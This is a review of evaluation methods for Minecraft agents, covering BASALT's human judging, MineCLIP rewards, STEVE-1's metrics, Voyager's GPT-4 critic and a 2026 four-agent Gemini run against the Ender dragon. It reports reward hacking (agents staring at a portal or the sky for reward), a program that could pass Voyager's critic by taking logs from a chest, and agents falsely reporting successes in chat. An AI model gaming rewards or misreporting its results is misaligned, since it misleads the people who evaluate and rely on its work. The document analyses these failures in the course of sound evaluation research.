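According to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the competition's official page, the public leaderboard of 2021 was based on a first round of votes from visitors and participants, and the final ranking was based on votes from paid contractors who were not competing. The two rankings were completely different. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the small number of public votes, although the judges also differed.

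More comparisons reduce random disagreement but do not remove a preference that most judges share. In their proposal, the organisers decided this wasn't a major problem for a competition, because teams should aim to satisfy the judges and not the organisers. They added that in real applications someone would have to make sure the verdicts matched what was actually valuable.

#### Finishing the task or looking human

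In 2021 the organisers ran separate comparisons to award a prize for the most human-like agent. KAIROS won both this prize and the main one, even though it used scripts, so it is unclear from the first places alone whether the judges distinguished human-likeness from task performance.

In 2022 every judge answered which player seemed more human-like just before the final question, which asked who was "better overall". *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), on UniTeam's entry, says the ratings combined task success and human-likeness. The organisers say the ratings were based only on which agent completed the task better, and their account is more reliable because they did the scoring. But "better overall" is a broader question than "better at the task", and some judges clearly considered both task success and human-likeness. One complained that a player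 in the pen task "did nothing and still behaved like a bot".

GoUp's waterfalls suggest that completion counted for more. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to people's but did poorly on all the other questions, including human-likeness. It still had the highest rating of any program on the waterfall task. A fuller analysis would use the published data to measure how strongly each detailed answer predicts the overall choice.

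### The dataset and a new count in 2026

The BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD) contains all the comparisons from 2022 and recordings of 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and the two experts. Researchers can have people compare a new agent with these recordings, so every new agent is measured against the same opponents. This makes results from different years easier to compare, although the new judges may have different standards.

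The dataset also includes 361 hours of people doing the four tasks. Milani and colleagues count 95% of these demonstrations as successes, but only in the sense that the player ended the episode by hand instead of dying or running out of time. The 95% therefore includes a cave search that ended after less than two seconds, probably by a misclick, and excludes several demonstrations in which players finished a waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out.

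Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, counted successes in the 2022 recordings. An agent passed the cave task if it entered a cave or ravine, and the waterfall task if it placed the water and had the waterfall in view at the end. The waterfall criterion drops the requirement that the waterfall be beautiful. The table shows the 2022 rating followed by the new success rate.

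| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | KAIROS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31, 36% | 0.56, 64% | −0.35, 27% | 1.94 and 2.52, 95% |
| Waterfall | 1.21, 36% | −0.10, 0% | −0.32, 0% | 1.94 and 2.42, 100% |
| Pen | 0.28, 18% | 0.02, 0% | −0.41, 0% | 2.46 and 2.52, 95% |
| House | 1.11, 91% | 0.04, 0% | −0.36, 0% | 2.28 and 2.34, 100% |

The ratings and success rates put the players in the same order on the cave task but diverge on the other tasks. GoUp finished a house far more often than a waterfall, but its ratings for the two tasks were similar, perhaps because few of its rivals could do either. UniTeam and KAIROS never completed a pen, so the gap between their ratings reflects how they failed. GoUp built a house almost as reliably as people did, but its rating was less than half theirs, presumably because the judges also cared about style and location.

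The success rates are imprecise because each agent had only 11 worlds per task. GoUp's 36% on waterfalls comes from four successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 65%.

Ryu and colleagues used the tasks to test their system, Mirror, which learns without rewards or recordings of people's key presses. One model generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next, and another learns by trial and error which actions make the game look like that video. Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and made a waterfall in 36%. Four agents built to follow written instructions, including STEVE-1, found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and made no waterfalls. No agent learned to build pens or houses, and only GoUp's scripts produced any.

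## MineDojo and STEVE-1: item counts and video-text similarity

BASALT's organisers paid people for every verdict on its four tasks, which would cost too much for a test with thousands of tasks. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assembled such a test for Minecraft and trained a model, MineCLIP, to score attempts at tasks that no program could check. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) used MineCLIP both to tell its agent what to do and to measure whether the agent had done it. The paper also counted the items the agent picked up.

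### Tasks with and without a success rule

MineDojo has 1,581 *programmatic tasks*, each with a function that takes the state of the game and returns success or failure. The tasks cover survival, gathering materials, making tools and fighting. Fan and colleagues generated them from templates by varying the target, the starting equipment and the surroundings. For example, getting wool is much easier for an agent that starts with shears beside a sheep than for one that has to make the shears first. One further task is to defeat the Ender dragon, the game's final boss.

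MineDojo's 1,560 *creative tasks* have an instruction but no reward function. The researchers wrote 216 of them, collected 1,042 from YouTube tutorials with annotators' help, and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. Examples are "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". DeepMind later tested SIMA 2 on MineDojo tasks.

Some creative tasks have a clear goal. It is usually obvious whether an agent has found an ocean, but the simulator doesn't provide the locations of oceans, and searching every block of a world would take too long, so Fan and colleagues classed "find an ocean" as a creative task.

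### MineCLIP as a reward

MineCLIP learned from 640,000 short clips of Minecraft videos on YouTube, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. Like CLIP, it converts text and images into lists of numbers and compares them, but it takes 16 frames of video at a time instead of a single image. One version combines the frames with a small transformer that accounts for their order, while a simpler version averages them.

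To reward an agent, Fan and colleagues gave MineCLIP the requested goal together with some alternatives. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives could include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP then estimated the probability P that the latest 16 frames matched the requested goal and not one of the others. With N descriptions in all, the reward at each step was

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

A random guess among four descriptions would be right 25% of the time, so the reward is P minus 0.25, with a floor of zero. P = 0.60 gives a reward of 0.35, and P = 0.20 gives none. Without the subtraction and the floor, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero, and success at milking one fell from 64.5% to 8.6%.

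This reward worked badly when the target stood still. An agent looking for a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, could learn to stare at the portal without approaching it, because every moment of staring earned a reward. For such tasks the researchers rewarded the change in probability, rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁. As with the Playhouse reward, the changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so further staring earns nothing. But this formula did poorly with moving animals, with 7.6% success at milking cows and none at hunting them, so the researchers had to choose a formula for each group of tasks.

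*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses another remedy. The agent receives a MineCLIP reward only when the similarity reaches a new high for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 when the requested item enters its inventory.

On eight programmatic tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP and a bonus when code detected success succeeded 37% of the time on average. The average was 45% with hand-written rewards that used hidden game data, and 7% with the bonus alone. Fan and colleagues call the first two methods comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But eight tasks are too few to show that the methods are equally good, and on the two sheep tasks the success rates were 52% and 42% with hand-written rewards, against 12% and 8% with MineCLIP.

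Errors in MineCLIP's scores can also affect what an agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), an agent trained to hunt a chicken, with the published MineCLIP supplying the reward, tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because that view earned a high reward. Retraining MineCLIP on a different set of YouTube videos improved results on all the hunting tasks.

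### How well MineCLIP agreed with people

Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to detect success. They averaged its rewards over each episode and split the averages into two groups with a standard clustering method. They counted an episode as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the groups' centres. They compared these classifications with human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each of four creative tasks.

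They report agreement as an *F1 score*,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of successes that the model passes, FP the number of failures that it wrongly passes, and FN the number of successes that it wrongly fails. A perfect judge scores 100%. A judge that passes everything scores 67% when successes and failures are equally common.

| Task | MineCLIP | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|
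| Find a Nether portal | 98.7% | 48.7% |
| Find an ocean | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4% | 80.6% |
| Lay carpet | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9% | 70.0% |
| Build a fence | 91.4% | 24.5% |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| Build a farm | 78.7% | 62.5% |
| Build a house | 63.7% | 52.9% |

The last five rows come from a harder test, which used 50 clips of human play per task and a set of clips that did not show the task. If the two sets were the same size, MineCLIP did worse on houses than a judge that passed every clip would have. The version that averages frames scored 37.4% on houses. MineCLIP was therefore very good at recognising oceans and holes but could not have replaced the people who judged BASALT's houses.

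The near-perfect scores in the first four rows also depend on the mix of episodes. Half were successes clear enough for people to label, and half were failures, so the averages were likely to fall into two groups. The clustering method always produces two groups, even when every attempt has failed. A researcher with a new task therefore needs some successful episodes before the boundary can separate successes from failures.

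Fan and colleagues then used MineCLIP to grade the agents they had trained on its rewards. By this measure, the agents dug a hole in 92% of episodes and laid carpet in 98%, but found an ocean in only 33%. These figures could still be wrong despite the good agreement on the labelled episodes, because the agents had also trained on MineCLIP's mistakes. People would have to label episodes from the trained agents to check the figures. Later suites such as *MCU* (2023) have a general model score videos against written criteria.

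### From a sentence to a goal

MineDojo's agent had trouble with instructions it hadn't been trained on. After training on 12 tasks, including hunting cows and sheep, it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts when told to hunt a pig. Lifshitz and colleagues built STEVE-1 to follow a much wider range of short instructions. They adapted it from OpenAI's VPT, using about $60 of computing.

STEVE-1's goals are lists of numbers that MineCLIP produces from 16-frame clips. For training, the researchers picked random moments in gameplay recordings and treated the clip at each moment as the goal of the actions that led up to it, going back at most ten seconds. If a recording shows a player walking to a tree and hitting it, the clip of the hitting becomes the goal for the walk. The agent learns which actions lead to which scenes without anyone having to write an instruction for each recording.

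A user can give STEVE-1 a video clip or a sentence as its goal. MineCLIP turns a sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a small network called the *prior* converts this into the embedding of a clip that would fit the sentence. The prior learned from 2,000 clips labelled by people and about 50,000 clip-text pairs that MineCLIP matched automatically.

Even with a goal, the agent often ignored it and played as VPT would have played anyway. The researchers countered this with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation. Before an agent chooses an action, its network gives every possible action a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. STEVE-1 computes the logits twice, with the goal z and without it, and combines them:

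logits = (1 + λ) f(o, z) − λ f(o).

Here o is what the agent has seen so far, and λ sets how strongly the goal affects the output. The researchers removed the goal from a tenth of the training data so that one network could produce both sets of logits.

Suppose that the agent can only dig or walk, and that it digs 10% of the time without a goal and 20% of the time when the goal is to get dirt. The goal has made digging likelier, but the agent still mostly walks. With λ = 6, the odds of digging become

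(0.2/0.8) × [(0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9)]⁶ ≈ 32,

and the agent digs 97% of the time. In the real agent, the best values were between about 5 and 7. Guidance multiplied the dirt it collected by 7.5 and the wood by 15.

### Counting items and distance

For tasks that involve gathering or travelling, Lifshitz and colleagues used scripted measures. An item's score was the largest number of it in the agent's inventory at any time in the episode,

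C = maxₜ nₜ,

where nₜ is the number held at step t. They did this for wooden logs, seeds and dirt. The score for travel was the greatest horizontal distance from the starting point. Each instruction got ten episodes of two and a half minutes, in the same ten worlds.

STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions when it was told in words to gather each item. When told to explore, it travelled 4.3 times as far. The dirt ratio is so large partly because VPT hardly ever collects dirt. OpenAI had also trained a version of VPT that accepted text, and STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt as that version in half the time.

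These measures take little compute and don't depend on MineCLIP. Taking the maximum also avoids penalising an agent that gathers wood and then uses it. But if the agent picks up five logs, turns them into planks and picks up three more, it scores five despite having collected eight.

Counts also work well for comparing instructions, as the results for dirt show.

| Instruction | Average dirt collected | 95% interval |
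|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| A longer instruction that strings together five phrases, among them "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

STEVE-1 collected about thirteen times as much dirt when told to get dirt as when told to break a flower, so the words clearly affected what it did. A longer instruction raised the count from 9.2 blocks to 26.7, which Lifshitz and colleagues present as an improvement in performance. It is less clear that the higher count is a better result, because the longer instruction asks for "a ton of dirt" and the short one does not. Someone who needs to fill a small hole might be satisfied with a single block and annoyed if the agent kept digging.

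Turning item counts into a success rate requires deciding how many blocks are enough. The *Tutorial* on running STEVE-1 from CraftJarvis, a group that publishes software for Minecraft agents, gives the command "mine log" and sets its episode filter to one mined log. A threshold like this can rank two agents differently than their average counts do. Suppose two agents are asked for some dirt. Agent A collects one block in every episode, while agent B collects 30 blocks in a third of its episodes and none in the rest. B's average is ten times A's, but A succeeds in every episode and B in only a third of them.

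STEVE-1 probably did not behave like B. The interval around its average of 9.2 implies that its episodes varied by only about five blocks, so most must have produced some dirt. Reporting the share of episodes with at least one block would have answered the question directly.

Scoring "go explore" by distance traveled has a similar weakness, because an agent that runs in a straight line scores higher than one that searches the nearby caves. Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that travel was easy for STEVE-1 because VPT runs around by default.

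### The closest moment

No simple count can show whether an agent has looked at the sky. For a wider set of tasks, Lifshitz and colleagues therefore measured how close the agent's video came to the goal in MineCLIP's terms. If g is the list of numbers for the goal and vₜ the list for the 16 frames ending at step t, the score is the smallest *cosine distance* in the episode:

d = minₜ [1 − g·vₜ/(|g||vₜ|)].

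The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction, and a lower score is better.

Because d depends only on the closest moment, a brief resemblance is enough for a good score. Sixteen frames last 0.8 seconds, so an episode contains about 187 separate stretches of that length. If aimless play resembled the goal in 1% of them, and the stretches were independent, 85% of aimless episodes would contain at least one match. The score also can't get worse as an episode goes on, so an agent that falls into a lake and immediately climbs out could score as well as one that swims until time runs out. This is sensible for a quick action such as opening the inventory, but not for one that should last, such as swimming. MineDojo's average over the whole episode has the opposite problem, since a brief success during two minutes of walking barely changes it.

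A more serious concern is that MineCLIP also defines the agent's goal. One of STEVE-1's most common mistakes was overgeneralising. Shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. Lifshitz and colleagues think this probably comes from MineCLIP's representation. If MineCLIP gives similar numbers to punching a cow and punching a pig, the agent may treat them as the same goal, and the distance will hardly change when it picks the wrong animal.

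Written instructions add another possible source of error, because the researchers measured the distance to the goal the prior produced from the sentence, not to the sentence itself. If the prior turned "go underwater" into a goal matching a clip of someone swimming on the surface, an agent that swam on the surface would score well even though it had not followed the instruction.

### Eleven goals and eleven tasks

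The design of the comparison was the best protection against these problems. Lifshitz and colleagues chose 11 short tasks, gave the agent each as a goal, and scored every video against all 11. This produced an 11 by 11 matrix with a row for each task and a column for each goal the agent received. If the agent follows its goals, the smallest distance in each row should be in the column for the same task. An agent that ignores its goals would behave similarly whichever goal it received.

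With clips as goals, the distance was smallest for the matching goal in nine of the 11 rows. The exceptions were digging, where the agent came closer when its goal was to get dirt, and going underwater, where it came closer when its goal was to swim. Neither is surprising, since getting dirt requires digging and swimmers often dip below the surface. If the agent had ignored its goals and the rows were independent, nine or more matches would happen about once in 50 million tries. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, although the figure is rough because the rows share the same videos.

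Many of MineCLIP's faults would not change this result. For example, if MineCLIP rated every video as too similar to digging, all 11 distances in the digging row would be too small, but their order would stay the same. A fault can change the order only if it affects the distance for behaviour under one goal more than under another.

The researchers also watched the videos themselves and recorded how often the agent completed each task. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the success rate when the task was the agent's goal. The next column gives the average rate when the agent had one of the ten other goals.

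| Task | Success with this goal | Average with the other goals | Highest rate with another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 100% | 20% | Dirt and seeds, 100% |
| Get dirt | 100% | 23% | Dig and seeds, 90% |
| Look at the sky | 100% | 18% | Leaves, 80% |
| Break leaves | 70% | 19% | Wood, 90% |
| Chop a tree | 100% | 9% | Leaves, 40% |
| Collect seeds | 50% | 10% | Flower, 30% |
| Break a flower | 20% | 3% | Wood, seeds and swim, 10% |
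| Explore | 100% | 20% | Swim, 100% |
| Swim | 80% | 40% | Explore, 90% |
| Go underwater | 40% | 11% | Swim, 50% |
| Open the inventory | 100% | 27% | Sky, 100% |

On average, the agent completed a task in 78% of episodes when that task was its goal and in 18% when it was not. People, rather than MineCLIP, judged whether the agent had completed the task. The 60-point gap is good evidence that the goal controlled much of the agent's behaviour. Every goal was tested in the same ten worlds, so the surroundings cannot explain the gap.

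Human judgments and MineCLIP distances differed on where the agent was confused. Lifshitz and colleagues found that, by human judgment, the agent completed three tasks more often when given a different goal: breaking leaves, swimming and going underwater. Of these, only going underwater was also an exception by MineCLIP distance. Each goal had ten episodes, so a difference of 10 percentage points is one video, and some of these exceptions may be due to chance.

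A task can also pass MineCLIP's test when the agent is bad at it. For breaking flowers, the smallest distance was in the right cell of the matrix, but the agent broke a flower in only two of ten episodes (20%). The matrix compares goals with each other, and under every other goal the agent broke flowers in at most 10% of episodes.

Each row shows which goal works best for a task, but a user would care more about the columns, which show everything the agent did after receiving one goal. When the goal was to collect seeds, the agent dug in all ten episodes and collected seeds in five. When the goal was to break a flower, it swam in seven. When the goal was to look at the sky, it did so every time but also opened its inventory every time, which would probably bother a user less than the unwanted digging.

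These hand-checked results all used clips as goals, so they cover only visual instructions. For written instructions, Lifshitz and colleagues report that the smallest value in the distance matrix was at the matching entry for most tasks, and the dirt counts support the same conclusion. They also removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data, about 10% of the total. STEVE-1 could still follow written instructions to dig holes and get dirt, probably because MineCLIP already connected the words with the right scenes. Text often worked less well than clips, which they attribute partly to the prior and partly to the ambiguity of words.

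### Twelve of thirteen tasks

Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 can "robustly" complete 12 of 13 tasks. The 13 are the 11 short tasks and two longer ones, building a tower and making wooden planks. They do not state what success rate counts as robust or which task the agent failed. The failed task was most likely breaking flowers, since it had the lowest rate and they call it less reliable than the others.

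The published rates show how much the total depends on the threshold. They combine hand-checked results for the short tasks with results for the two longer tasks, 50% for towers and 70% for planks.

| Success rate required | Tasks passed, of 13 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 100% | 6 |

On these figures, STEVE-1 passes exactly 12 tasks only if the threshold is above 20% and no higher than 40%. An agent that goes underwater in four of ten attempts can do the task, but few people would call its performance robust.

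The choice of tasks affects the score as much as the threshold does. On a later test, STEVE-1 succeeded in 20% of mining tasks, 13% of fighting tasks, 7% of smelting tasks and none of the crafting tasks, an average of 10%. The system in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), in which GPT-4o plans and a smaller vision-language model controls the character, averaged 85%.

The two longer tasks required *prompt chaining*, in which a person splits a request into steps and gives the agent one step at a time. For the first half of the tower episode, STEVE-1 received a clip of someone getting dirt, and for the second half, a clip of someone building a tower. For the planks, it first received a clip of someone collecting wood. When given only the final goal, it almost never succeeded at either task.

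The scores of 50% and 70% therefore measure the agent together with a person who knows that towers need blocks and planks need logs. They are useful to someone willing to give directions step by step. A player who only asked for a tower would have seen a success rate close to zero. Lifshitz and colleagues suggested that a language model could supply the steps instead.

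## Voyager: counting discoveries and letting the agent check its own work

STEVE-1 could build a tower only when a person broke the job into steps. In Voyager, another Minecraft agent from 2023, a language model chooses the tasks, writes a program for each one and decides whether the program worked. Voyager keeps and reuses the programs it judges successful. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent around OpenAI's GPT-4, which at that time accepted only text, and trained no model themselves. They measured the agent's performance separately, mostly by counting what it had collected or made.

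### One task through the loop

Voyager controls its character without seeing the screen, through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A Mineflayer program can look up the bot's position, inventory and surrounding blocks, and can make the bot do things such as walk to a point or attack a pig.

GPT-4 does three jobs, each with its own prompt. It proposes the next task as the *curriculum*, writes the code for that task, and judges the result as the *critic*. Wang and colleagues call this last job *self-verification*.

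Suppose the curriculum proposes "Craft 1 stone shovel". GPT-4 writes a program and Mineflayer runs it, but the bot has no sticks. The game returns messages that the shovel needs two more sticks and that the sticks need two more planks. The critic receives the task and the bot's current state, finds no shovel in the inventory, and returns its reasoning, a verdict of failure and a critique, which might be to make sticks first. GPT-4 then rewrites the program to check for sticks and planks before crafting. This time the inventory contains a shovel and the critic returns success. Voyager stores the program in its *skill library*, where GPT-4 can build on it for later tasks. If four rounds of code fail, Voyager records the task as failed and gets another from the curriculum.

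### What the critic can see

The critic receives the bot's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the names of nearby blocks, the contents of known chests, and the time and type of terrain. It doesn't receive the program or a record of what happened while the program ran. Its prompt contains worked examples of how to infer success from this final state. The table lists four of them, with one way each inference could go wrong.

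| Task | Sign of success in the prompt | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | Two oak logs and two spruce logs in the inventory | The bot had the logs before the task began |
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The flesh came from an earlier zombie |
| Eat something | A full hunger bar | The bar was already full |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | The wheat belongs to a village farm |

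The signs can also be missing after a real success, since a zombie sometimes drops no flesh. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-verification occasionally fails, as when the critic did not recognise string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The prompt includes an example for zombies but none for spiders.

If the critic wrongly fails a finished task, the bot usually still has the items in the next round, so the critic can check again. But if it wrongly passes an unfinished task, the loop ends and a faulty program enters the library, where later programs may rely on it. Each round in which the bot fails is also another chance for the critic to make this second error, as each extra video clip is in Du and colleagues' method.

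The prompt that GPT-4 receives for writing code mentions that the critic's check depends on the final inventory. For "mine 3 wood logs", a program could take three logs from a chest and probably pass. Wang and colleagues describe no such case. Voyager does not train on the critic's verdicts, so it has less opportunity to learn such tricks than the robots that learned to exploit their reward models through reinforcement learning.

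Wang and colleagues don't report how often the critic was right in self-verification. They did test whether Voyager could find the relevant program in its library, and the right one was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

Voyager does limit its tasks to ones that the critic has a good chance of judging. Under the curriculum prompt, GPT-4 must avoid tasks that can't be verified from the player's status, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a set size. The prompt rules out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, so the critic's wheat example covers a kind of task that the curriculum should never propose. This restriction makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also means that Voyager's record of completed tasks includes almost none of the kind that BASALT's judges had to assess.

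### Items, tools and distance

For their main results, Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general methods for getting language models to plan and act. None was made for Minecraft, so the researchers adapted them and told each to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". Each method had three trials of up to 160 *prompting iterations*, or rounds of writing and running code.

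The first measure was the number of different items the agent obtained. A false verdict from the critic cannot directly raise this number, since an item counts only if the agent actually obtained it. Over three trials, Voyager obtained 63, 58 and 67 items; AutoGPT obtained 11, 22 and 25; Reflexion obtained 5 each time; and ReAct obtained 4, 4 and 2. By these counts, Voyager obtained about 3.2 times as many items as AutoGPT. Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the ratio as 3.3, while the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gives 3.1. Three trials are few, but Voyager's worst result is more than double the best result of any other method, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

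Every item counts equally. In the third trial, a diamond sword and a block of dirt each added one to the total, while oak, birch and spruce planks together added three. That is reasonable if the aim is variety, but an agent that wandered through several forests could outscore one that spent the same time making a single difficult tool.

The second measure accounts for difficulty. Minecraft's tools form a *technology tree* in which wooden tools give access to stone, stone tools to iron, and iron tools to diamonds. The table shows the average number of iterations before an agent made its first tool at each level.

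| Tool | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102, in one trial of three | Never | Never |

ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. Voyager's widely quoted "15.3×" advantage is the ratio of 92 to 6 in the first row. It is much less certain than the advantage in items, because AutoGPT's trials had a standard deviation of 72 iterations around the average of 92. According to the published milestones, AutoGPT made iron tools in all three trials, but the item list for its first trial contains no tools. The two measures may come from separate runs.

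Averages like these leave out failed trials. Voyager's figure of 102 iterations for diamond tools comes from the one trial out of three that succeeded. If the two failed trials were counted at the 160-iteration limit, the average would be about 141.

The numbers also depend on how well the prompts suit the model. In *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), which extends the agent, GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one. It made an iron one within 30 iterations in only two of three trials. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts were tuned to GPT-4. Comparing the two models by these milestones would partly measure how well each model suits the prompts.

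The third measure was distance, which Wang and colleagues assessed by drawing the smallest circle around the places where each agent had consulted GPT-4. By this standard, Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the other methods. Travel is a poor guide to achievement, though. Over the three trials combined, ReAct crossed ten kinds of terrain and AutoGPT nine, yet AutoGPT obtained 58 items and ReAct only ten.

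None of the three measures penalises dying. In these experiments, an agent that died came back nearby with its inventory intact, so a reckless agent lost little more than time.

#### Removing the critic

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without self-verification, and the number of items it discovered fell by 73%, to about 17. This was the largest drop from removing any single kind of feedback. The critic was therefore useful, but the experiment does not show that its judgments were accurate.

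Without a critic, Voyager can't tell when a task is finished. The researchers therefore had it write four rounds of code for every task, even when the first round succeeded, so 160 iterations covered only 40 tasks. Voyager also lost the critiques that helped GPT-4 repair its code. Either change could account for much of the drop in discoveries, even if the critic's verdicts were often wrong. To measure the critic's accuracy, people or a program with access to the game's full history would need to check a sample of its verdicts.

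### When a user chooses the task

The item count closely matches the other methods' instruction to get "as many items as possible." It is a much weaker measure of whether an agent can do what a particular user wants, because Voyager set its own tasks and an agent can obtain gravel or granite by accident while digging for something else. The count also cannot measure language conditionality, because every trial had the same broad aim.

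Another experiment suggests that much of the score came from choosing tasks well. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's curriculum with random picks from 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, the number of items the bot discovered fell by 93%, an even larger drop than without the critic. Many tasks came up before the bot had the tools for them. Requests from a user who asks for whatever they need are closer to the random picks than to GPT-4's curriculum.

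The fourth published measure comes closer to testing how well the agent follows instructions. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world, and asked for four items that Voyager had not obtained in its earlier trials. GPT-4 first broke each request into smaller goals. Each cell below gives the number of successes in three attempts and the average number of iterations the successful attempts took. Each attempt was limited to 50 iterations.

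| Request | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3, after 19 | 2, after 36 | 1, after 39 |
| Golden sword | 3, after 18 | 3, after 30 | 1, after 30 |
| Bucket of lava | 3, after 21 | 3, after 27 | 0 |
| Compass | 3, after 18 | 3, after 26 | 2, after 30 |

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT without the library failed every time. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate on similar requests could be as low as about 74%. It still succeeded in 11 attempts without the library, so the stored programs improved its speed more than its success rate.

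All four requests name an item, so checking the inventory is enough to tell whether the bot has it. A request such as "make a compass, but leave the village alone" would be harder to score and harder for Voyager to follow. Leaving the village alone isn't a step, so GPT-4 could drop it when breaking the request into goals, and a critic that checks those goals one at a time could then pass a bot that had damaged the village. The researchers publish Voyager's code under the MineDojo account, where they warn users that the breakdown is occasionally illogical and advise running it again if the goals look wrong, which relies on the user's own judgement.

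### Buildings and a critic with eyes

Voyager could not see, so people took over as the critic when the task was to build a Nether portal and a house. They looked at the structure and described what was wrong, and GPT-4 revised the code. In a second setup, people acted as the curriculum and divided the building into smaller steps. Wang and colleagues show pictures of the progress but give no success rates, so they show that the method can work with human help, but not how often.

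Smyth and Suglia later gave the critic a screenshot from the bot's viewpoint along with the usual text. They asked for each of five structures ten times and checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

| Structure | Successes according to the critic | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 blocks high | 7 | 7 |
| Wall, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Staircase | 6 | 6 |
| Nether portal | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid with three tiers | 4 | 2 |

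Overall, the critic passed 20 attempts, of which 18 were real successes. It wrongly passed only two of the 32 failures, but both were pyramids, so half of the pyramids it passed were failures. One picture probably cannot show all sides of a pyramid, whereas a pole is easy to see at a glance. Good accuracy on simple shapes is therefore weak evidence that the critic could judge houses. The test also did not cover whether a building was attractive or suited its surroundings.

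The screenshot also meant that, in every task, the bot had to move to where its work was visible. In one example in the prompt, an attempt fails because no pole is in view, whether or not the bot built one. BASALT similarly asked agents to turn slowly and show their houses to the judges. Smyth and Suglia note that the bot sometimes chose a poor viewpoint, which could make a finished building look like a failure.

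### Four agents and one dragon

Voyager's best trial ended with a diamond sword. Three years later, in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon into a new, randomly generated world and asked them to finish the game by defeating the Ender dragon. Like Voyager, the agents wrote Mineflayer programs. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

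The researchers did not supply a curriculum, a critic or a starting library of skills. They gave the agents general instructions, the same for any environment, to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and share what they learned. The agents divided up the work through the game's chat. One estimated the position of the underground portal to the dragon's realm by throwing two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the portal, and calculating where their paths crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres off.

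#### A goal the game can recognise

This goal is unusually easy to score. Minecraft has a built-in achievement for defeating the dragon, "Free the End", and the server log recorded that one of the players had earned it. Nobody had to watch the 27 hours of play or set a threshold for success, such as how high a cup must be lifted. A new world starts with a living dragon, so the achievement could not be left over from earlier play, unlike the rotten flesh in a bot's inventory.

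The wording of the request also helped. It made the dragon's defeat "the only criterion" and allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. A person who asks for a house usually has unstated wishes about where it should stand and what it should look like. Faldor and colleagues ruled out such wishes in advance, so the score was unlikely to differ from what the speaker meant.

The achievement does not show whether the agents met the condition about the rules, which is harder to judge. The researchers confirmed that none of the programs used a server command. They also had a fifth agent, the Observer, watch for cheating and exploited flaws in the evaluation, and reviewed a sample of the logs themselves. Neither check found any. Some tactics are still open to judgement. When the dragon got stuck, for example, all four agents jumped into the void to die, so that its empty realm would unload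 and reset. Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also use the jump as a shortcut home.

An independent record was valuable because the agents' chat reports were sometimes false, and a scorer that relied on them could have accepted the false claims. One agent's program reported a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Another agent reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after it had burned to death, and a teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

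#### What one verdict leaves out

A single verdict at the end doesn't measure how well the team played. The agents died 605 times, 69 of them because of the dragon, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The verdict would have been the same without the deaths or with fewer errors. The agents fought for hours before one realised, about 21 hours into the run, that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. A user paying for the run might care about this, because the model calls up to the win cost about $520 at the introductory list price.

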